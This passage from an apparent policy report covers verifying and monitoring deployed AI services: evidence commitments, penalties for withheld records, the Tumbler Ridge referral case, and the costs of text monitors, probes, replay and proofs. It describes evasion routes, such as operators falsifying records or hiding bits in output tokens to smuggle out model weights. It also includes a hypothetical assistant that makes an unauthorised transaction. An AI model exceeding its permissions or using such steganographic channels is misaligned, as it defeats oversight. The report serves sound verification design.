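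The text also has to be authentic. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that investigators hash digital evidence when they collect it, store it where nobody can alter it, and log every transfer. If the verifier already holds a commitment from the day of the conversation, it can check whether the operator edited the text before the investigators arrived. Neither step identifies who sent the requests. Someone who steals an account's key can send requests under its owner's name, so investigators need payment records, network addresses or other evidence to connect the text to a person.

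Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a hypothetical case to show how certainty depends on access. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The company that supplies the model can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate that finding as high confidence. The financial firm has logs of prompts and tool calls but can't examine the model, so it has medium confidence in its account of what happened. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the assistant behaved harmfully, but can't tell whether the model or its inputs were the cause. The supplier has also updated the model by the time the regulator investigates, and the regulator has low confidence in its conclusion about the cause.

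They would have investigators grade each claim separately in this way and consider whether anyone attacked the system at all. A model that works as its developer intended can still produce a harmful output. Whether there was an attack affects the sanction, because a customer who tricked a model into helping with a crime deserves different treatment from one who received a dangerous answer to an innocent question.

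### When the operator does not produce a record

A commitment shows that a record existed. If the operator can't produce it later, the verifier has to decide whether the loss was an accident. Treating every missing record as proof of a breach would punish operators for disk failures, but accepting every excuse would let them delete incriminating records.

One solution is to tolerate a few losses. Suppose disk failures destroy one record in 10,000, and inspectors visit only if at least three of 3,200 challenged records are missing. They would then visit an honest operator unnecessarily about 0.4% of the time, and an operator missing one record in 1,000 about 62% of the time, or 86% over two rounds of challenges. The calculation assumes that records disappear independently, but a broken disk can destroy thousands at once, so the operator would need to keep a second copy elsewhere. The rule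 must also list the deletions that the law requires, or an operator could blame any loss on a customer's privacy request.

Before inspecting, the verifier can ask for a backup copy of the missing record and challenge more records from the same account, machine and hour. Several missing records from one customer are much more suspicious than the same number scattered over a month. Under a rule against undeclared workloads, the verifier can also count the chip time behind a missing record as undeclared. The operator then has to account for that time with other evidence, such as power measurements.

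An outright refusal to provide a record is easier to judge but harder to deal with. The penalty for withholding the record has to be at least as large as the penalty for the breach it might reveal. If withholding it carried a fine of only €1 million, a guilty operator facing a €10 million fine for the breach would keep the evidence secret. Article 101 of the EU AI Act follows this principle for general-purpose models by setting the same maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules and for failing to supply the information or access that the Commission requests. That maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

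American federal courts are more cautious about electronic records that a party has lost. They can presume that the records were unfavourable to that party only if they find that it intended to deprive its opponent of them. A regulator that wanted a stricter presumption would need a statute providing for it.

No court can compel a state that refuses access. The verifier can only report the refusal to the other governments in the agreement. In 1993, after North Korea denied International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors access to two sites, the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. Such a report can lead to sanctions, but it doesn't give the inspectors the missing evidence.

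### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for breaking its usage policy. Staff then had to decide whether the account had broken the policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, put the toll at eight dead and 27 injured.

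In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. The Standard quoted the threshold with "or" instead of "and", as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others." A detailed plan with no date might be credible without being imminent, in which case it would meet only the "or" version.

OpenAI's staff reportedly disagreed about the decision. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson, describes roughly a dozen employees reviewing the activity, some of whom wanted to contact the police. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended a referral, but that the global affairs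 team, which handles public relations and political relationships, overruled them. If these allegations, which come from one side of a dispute, are true, giving the decision to people who weren't responsible for the company's image might have changed the outcome, while better detection would not have.

After the attack, OpenAI contacted the police itself and discovered that the shooter had a second account. The ban had not kept the shooter off the service. A ban can also leave an operator knowing less about a dangerous person, who may move to an unmonitored model or to an account the operator hasn't connected to the old one.

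Later in February, OpenAI executives met Canadian ministers, who called the meeting disappointing. The company then changed its policy. OpenAI said it would report the same account to the police if it found it now, according to the news story *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. In its complaint, quoted in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026), the province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Nobody can know what the RCMP, Canada's national police force, would have done with a report eight months before the attack, but police may have information that an operator lacks, such as whether a person owns guns or has threatened someone before.

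The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In its letter, OpenAI promised to cooperate with the police investigation, which is different from giving records to a government that is suing the company. Even if a court orders OpenAI to hand over the records, the province will have no earlier commitment to check their completeness against.

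### When operators have to report

A lower threshold for referrals brings more false reports. Suppose, in another invented example, that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a month for violent content, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Reporting the 100 most alarming accounts might include five of the ten, and reporting 1,000 might include eight. The police would get three more chances to prevent an attack and make 897 more visits to people who posed no threat. By Edelson's account, OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* after the shooting that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced.

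The law gives operators limited guidance. California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, it covers incidents involving the model, not a user who describes an attack. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a company using such a system must also inform the provider and the authorities, and takes over the provider's reporting duty if it can't reach the provider.

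The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant. It requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than credible and imminent planning. It is less clear how far the duty covers private chatbot conversations, because lawmakers wrote it for services that store and share what people post.

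### Wrongly flagged users and appeals

A false accusation can continue to harm someone after the police have dismissed it. In 2022, the *New York Times* reported that a father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Google's system flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, and he lost his email, photographs and phone number. The system had correctly recognised what was in the pictures, but it had no information about why he took them. A security researcher who asks a model for an exploit can be wrongly accused for the same reason.

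European law gives users some protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can generally demand human review of a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons for suspending an account and to offer a free complaints process for six months afterward, though whether it applies to chatbots is uncertain. Before the Commission fines an operator under Article 101 of the AI Act, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the operator's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

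A user whose account is suspended should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision and who can read the conversation. This requires the operator to keep the text for as long as the user can appeal. If the operator deletes the text earlier, it should also stop using the alert against the user, because nobody can check the alert any more. A formal appeal for every refused answer would be excessive, since the user can rephrase the question.

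Explaining a suspension can help a guilty user. Someone who learns which sentence caused the alert can leave it out next time, and a person under police investigation may destroy evidence if told of the suspension. In such cases, the operator could delay the notice while an independent reviewer examines the full record. The delay needs a fixed limit, or the user may never learn that there is a decision to challenge.

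Appeals also reveal some of the monitor's mistakes, but they can miss most of them. Suppose an operator suspends 1,000 innocent users, 20% of them appeal, and reviewers restore 90% of those accounts. The operator sees 180 mistakes, while 820 innocent users remain suspended. To estimate the true number, the operator would have to review a random sample of the suspensions that nobody appealed.

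## A worked comparison of costs for one large service

Monitoring requires people to review alerts and hear appeals, and storage and chips for most of the rest. The amounts vary enormously with the kind of access, so it helps to work them out for a single service.

Suppose a service processes a trillion tokens a day in 500 million requests. Each request has 1,500 tokens in and 500 out, which is closer to a chat than the 9,000-token request in earlier examples. The model has 100 billion weights, so a day's traffic takes 10^12 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^23 operations. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^15 operations a second at 30% utilisation, this keeps about 7,700 chips busy. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the operator spends about $555,000 a day, or roughly $200 million a year. The $3 is an assumption, and a different price would change the dollar figures for computing below in proportion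 but not the percentages.

### How the example compares with real services

A trillion tokens a day is a modest volume by the standards of late 2026. Customers who build on Google's own models sent and received nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 46 trillion a day, more than four times the rate a year earlier. ByteDance's Doubao models reached 180 trillion a day in June, according to 第一财经's *火山引擎总裁谭待：豆包大模型日均Tokens使用量已突破180万亿* (2026).

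These totals are hard to compare because companies count tokens differently. 虎嗅网's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026) puts Google's traffic at 107 trillion tokens a day on a broad count that includes its other products, and notes that one company's broad and narrow counts can differ nearly fourfold.

For Google's 46 trillion tokens, the storage and cost in this example would be 46 times as large. The percentages would stay about the same for a model of the same size.

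### Storing the evidence

At 500 bytes per request, usage records take up 250 gigabytes a day. Text takes up about 4 terabytes a day, at about four bytes per token. Activations from one layer, with 8,192 numbers per token at two bytes each, take up about 16 petabytes a day, which is 4,000 times as much as the text. A model with 60 such layers would produce nearly 1,000 petabytes a day, and the 80-layer model in the earlier examples would produce about 1,300.

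*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a price of about €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive in early 2026, or €18 per terabyte. The table shows what the operator would pay for enough drives to hold 30 days or two years of evidence. Once the drives are full, the operator can overwrite the oldest data instead of buying more.

| Evidence | Data per day | Drives for 30 days | Drives for two years |
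|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | 250 GB | €130 | €3,300 |
| Text | 4 TB | €2,100 | €52,000 |
| Activations, one layer | 16 PB | €8.8 million | €214 million |
| Activations, 60 layers | 980 PB | €530 million | €12.8 billion |

These prices cover only bare drives. Servers, electricity and a second copy could make the real cost several times higher, but storing two years of text would still cost less than renting the chips for a day. Storage prices therefore don't justify deleting text after 30 days, though an operator may have good reasons to do so, such as privacy.

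Storing activations from every layer would be too expensive, since the drives to hold even 30 days of them would cost more than twice as much as a year of chip rental. An operator could afford to keep one layer for 30 days, but this would be a poor use of €8.8 million, because an operator that has the text, the weights and the settings can recompute any layer by running the request again. For a 2,000-token request, that takes a little over one second on one chip. A monitor should therefore read activations as the model produces them and let the chips overwrite them.

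Outside signals can also produce a lot of data. The current sensor described earlier took about 200,000 measurements a second. At two bytes per measurement, sensors on all 7,700 chips would record about 270 terabytes a day, far more than the text of every conversation. But the operator doesn't have to keep the raw recordings. If the software reduces each five-second window to 25 numbers and starts a new window every second, the total falls to about 67 gigabytes a day. Recording each rack's total traffic every five minutes would produce less than a megabyte a day.

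### Running the monitors

A text monitor with 10 billion weights, a tenth the size of the main model, adds about 10% to the computation if it processes every token. This requires 770 more chips, which cost $56,000 a day. The true cost may be lower, because the monitor can process the tokens of a finished text in parallel, while the main model has to generate them one at a time. Screening the traffic in two stages would reduce the added computation to about 4%, at a cost of $24,000 a day, if the operator matched the ratio Anthropic achieved in the tests described earlier.

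A probe needs almost no arithmetic. The one that Reflection AI built uses 690,000 operations per token, which would add 0.0003% to the model's arithmetic and occupy a single chip for less than 40 minutes a day. That figure excludes the work of moving activations to the probe and holding back each token until it has a score. Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% drop in output when the probe shared one of the model's four chips. This service would need about 390 more chips, at $28,000 a day, to make up for a loss of that size, so the probe would cost slightly more than the two-stage text monitor.

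That may be too pessimistic, since the measurement comes from a first version on a few chips. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's combination of a probe and a text classifier adds less than 1%, or under $5,600 a day. A probe's cost therefore depends mainly on how well engineers fit it into the serving software. Alfano and colleagues did this for vLLM and SGLang, which many operators use to run models. An operator with its own software would have to do the work itself.

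Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Part of that total went to training and research. If half of the total paid for inference, a monitor that raised inference costs by 10% would cost about $500 million a quarter, and one that raised them by 1% would cost about $50 million.

### Replaying or proving a sample

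A verifier that replays 3,200 requests a day checks 0.00064% of this service's traffic. The work takes one chip about 70 minutes and costs less than $4. Replaying 3 million requests a day, enough to detect one false record in a million, covers 0.6% of the traffic. That takes 46 chips and costs about $3,300 a day.

For the smaller sample, the computing would cost far less than a secure building, guards and inspectors. If the facility uses one eight-chip server, like the one in the earlier example, renting it costs $576 a day, even if it is idle most of the time.

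Proving a small sample of tokens is also cheap. Proving a token takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as normal inference, so proving one token in a million adds less than 0.01% to the total, or about $50 a day. However, the verifier has to choose the tokens carefully, because each token depends on all the text before it and a proof has to cover that text too. If the verifier picked a million output tokens from a million different requests, the operator would have to prove an average of 1,750 tokens for each, and the added computation would rise to between 12% and 17%. If the verifier picked 500 complete requests instead, the operator would prove only a million tokens in total, and the added computation would stay below 0.01%.

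A sample of 500 requests, though, gives a 95% chance of catching an operator only if at least 0.6% of the records are false. Proving a larger sample of 3,200 requests would cost about $300 a day.

No system can yet do this routinely for a large commercial model. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is too low for these requests. Attestable, a start-up that announced a proof system in August 2026, allows 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. But the company describes its results, from a single H100, as alpha (an early test version). Its system also requires the model to do its main calculations with whole numbers, so an operator might have to convert the model before proving anything. Attestable says both restrictions are temporary.

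Estimates in this area go out of date quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models, and proposed using private inference methods to check the operator's work with less computation. This approach could suit a customer who suspects that the operator has substituted a weaker model. It would suit a regulator less well, because private inference also prevents an ordinary text monitor from reading the conversation.

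### The costs in one table

The figures below are for the trillion-token service. The replay row covers samples of 3,200 to 3 million requests a day, and the proof row covers a sample of 500 requests a day.

| Access | Daily data | Added compute | Added delay | Changes to the operator's software | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside signals | Under 1 MB for traffic totals; 67 GB for processed power readings | Almost none | None | None for power sensors; a limiter or separate device for traffic | How busy the chips are |
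| Usage records | 250 GB | Almost none | None | Few, since billing already needs the records | Who the customers are and how much they use |
| Text monitor | 4 TB if the operator keeps the text | 10%, or about 4% in two stages | 0.1 seconds to check a request, 0.5 for a streamed answer, 10 if the operator holds the whole answer | A second model, with control over the output | Customers' conversations |
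| Probe | Scores only | 0.0003% in arithmetic; about 5% in one test | About 0.1 seconds | Changes inside the serving software, and a new probe for each model | What the conversations are about; details of the model if activations leave the system |
| Replay | 4 TB of text and 16 GB of hashes | 0.00064% to 0.6% | None, or up to 0.1 seconds with a gateway device | Logs of seeds, versions and batch sizes | Sampled conversations and the weights, inside the replay facility |
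| Proofs | 4 TB of text and about 9 GB of proofs | Under 0.01% | None | A separate program to make the proofs | Sampled answers, but not the weights |

The replay and proof rows include all the text, since the verifier may choose any request. The figure for hashes assumes one 32-byte hash per request.

The kind of access that uses the least chip time isn't always the easiest for an operator to accept. Replaying 3,200 requests takes almost no chip time, but the operator has to take its weights to a facility that it doesn't fully control. A text monitor that runs on the operator's own machines uses thousands of times as much chip time but reveals none of the operator's secrets.

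### Long agent sessions

A chat question uses about 1,000 tokens, while a coding agent that runs all day can use 7 million, according to 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026). A trillion tokens is therefore enough for a billion chat questions or for running about 140,000 such agents for a day.

Suppose every request comes from an agent and has 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the operator has already cached 120,000 of the input tokens. The service then handles only 7.75 million requests a day, and the usage records shrink to 4 gigabytes. The model has to process only 9,000 tokens per request, so the service needs about 540 chips instead of 7,700, ignoring the extra attention computation that long texts require.

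If the text monitor has no cache and rereads all 129,000 tokens each time, it still needs 770 chips, so a monitor a tenth the size of the model would need more chips than the model does. With its own cache it would need only 54 chips, but the operator would have to find memory for a second cache for every active session. Using summaries of the earlier text would avoid this, but with the risk of omissions described above.

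An operator that pays another company to monitor long sessions may also face higher prices. According to a comparison by Epoch AI, OpenAI doubles its input price and charges 1.5 times as much for output when a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, while Claude's price per token stays the same. Splitting the session into shorter pieces would avoid the surcharge, but the monitor would lose the context that makes it useful.

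Replay becomes more expensive for the same reason. If the facility has to process all 129,000 tokens for each challenge, 3,200 challenges take 76 hours of chip time and cost about $230. Three million challenges would take more than five times as much computation as the service itself. The verifier could avoid most of this computation by challenging consecutive requests from the same session, since the facility would process their shared text only once. But 100 requests from one session are weaker evidence of the operator's general honesty than 100 from different sessions, because false records may be concentrated in a few sessions.

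Neither proof system could handle a request this long.

### When the verifier distrusts the operator

The table's figures for text monitors and probes assume that the operator runs them honestly. A verifier that doubts this can re-run the monitor on a sample of requests, which costs a tenth as much as replaying the main model. The verifier could also require an enclave for all traffic. If the enclave slows the service by 3%, the operator needs about 240 more chips, which together cost $17,000 a day.

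The verifier would also want hashes from a gateway device, and the hashing hardware is cheap. If the service wraps each output token in 200 bytes of formatting, it sends out 50 terabytes a day, or an average of 4.6 gigabits a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that about an eighth of a $4,000 programmable chip could hash 410 gigabits a second. The device would delay traffic by 10 to 100 milliseconds, which few customers would notice. If the operator couldn't rebuild the formatting later, it would have to store all 50 terabytes a day, and drives to hold two years of output would cost about €650,000 instead of €52,000.

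The largest expense could come from making replay exact. Without exact replay, a dishonest operator can hide 0.1 bits in each output token. On the original service of short requests, that comes to 3 gigabytes a day, enough to smuggle out a new model with 100 billion weights in about 64 days. If the operator prevents this with software that cuts throughput by 20%, like the system mentioned earlier, it needs a quarter more chips, which cost $139,000 a day, more than twice as much as the text monitor. Recording batch sizes instead would avoid nearly all of this cost.
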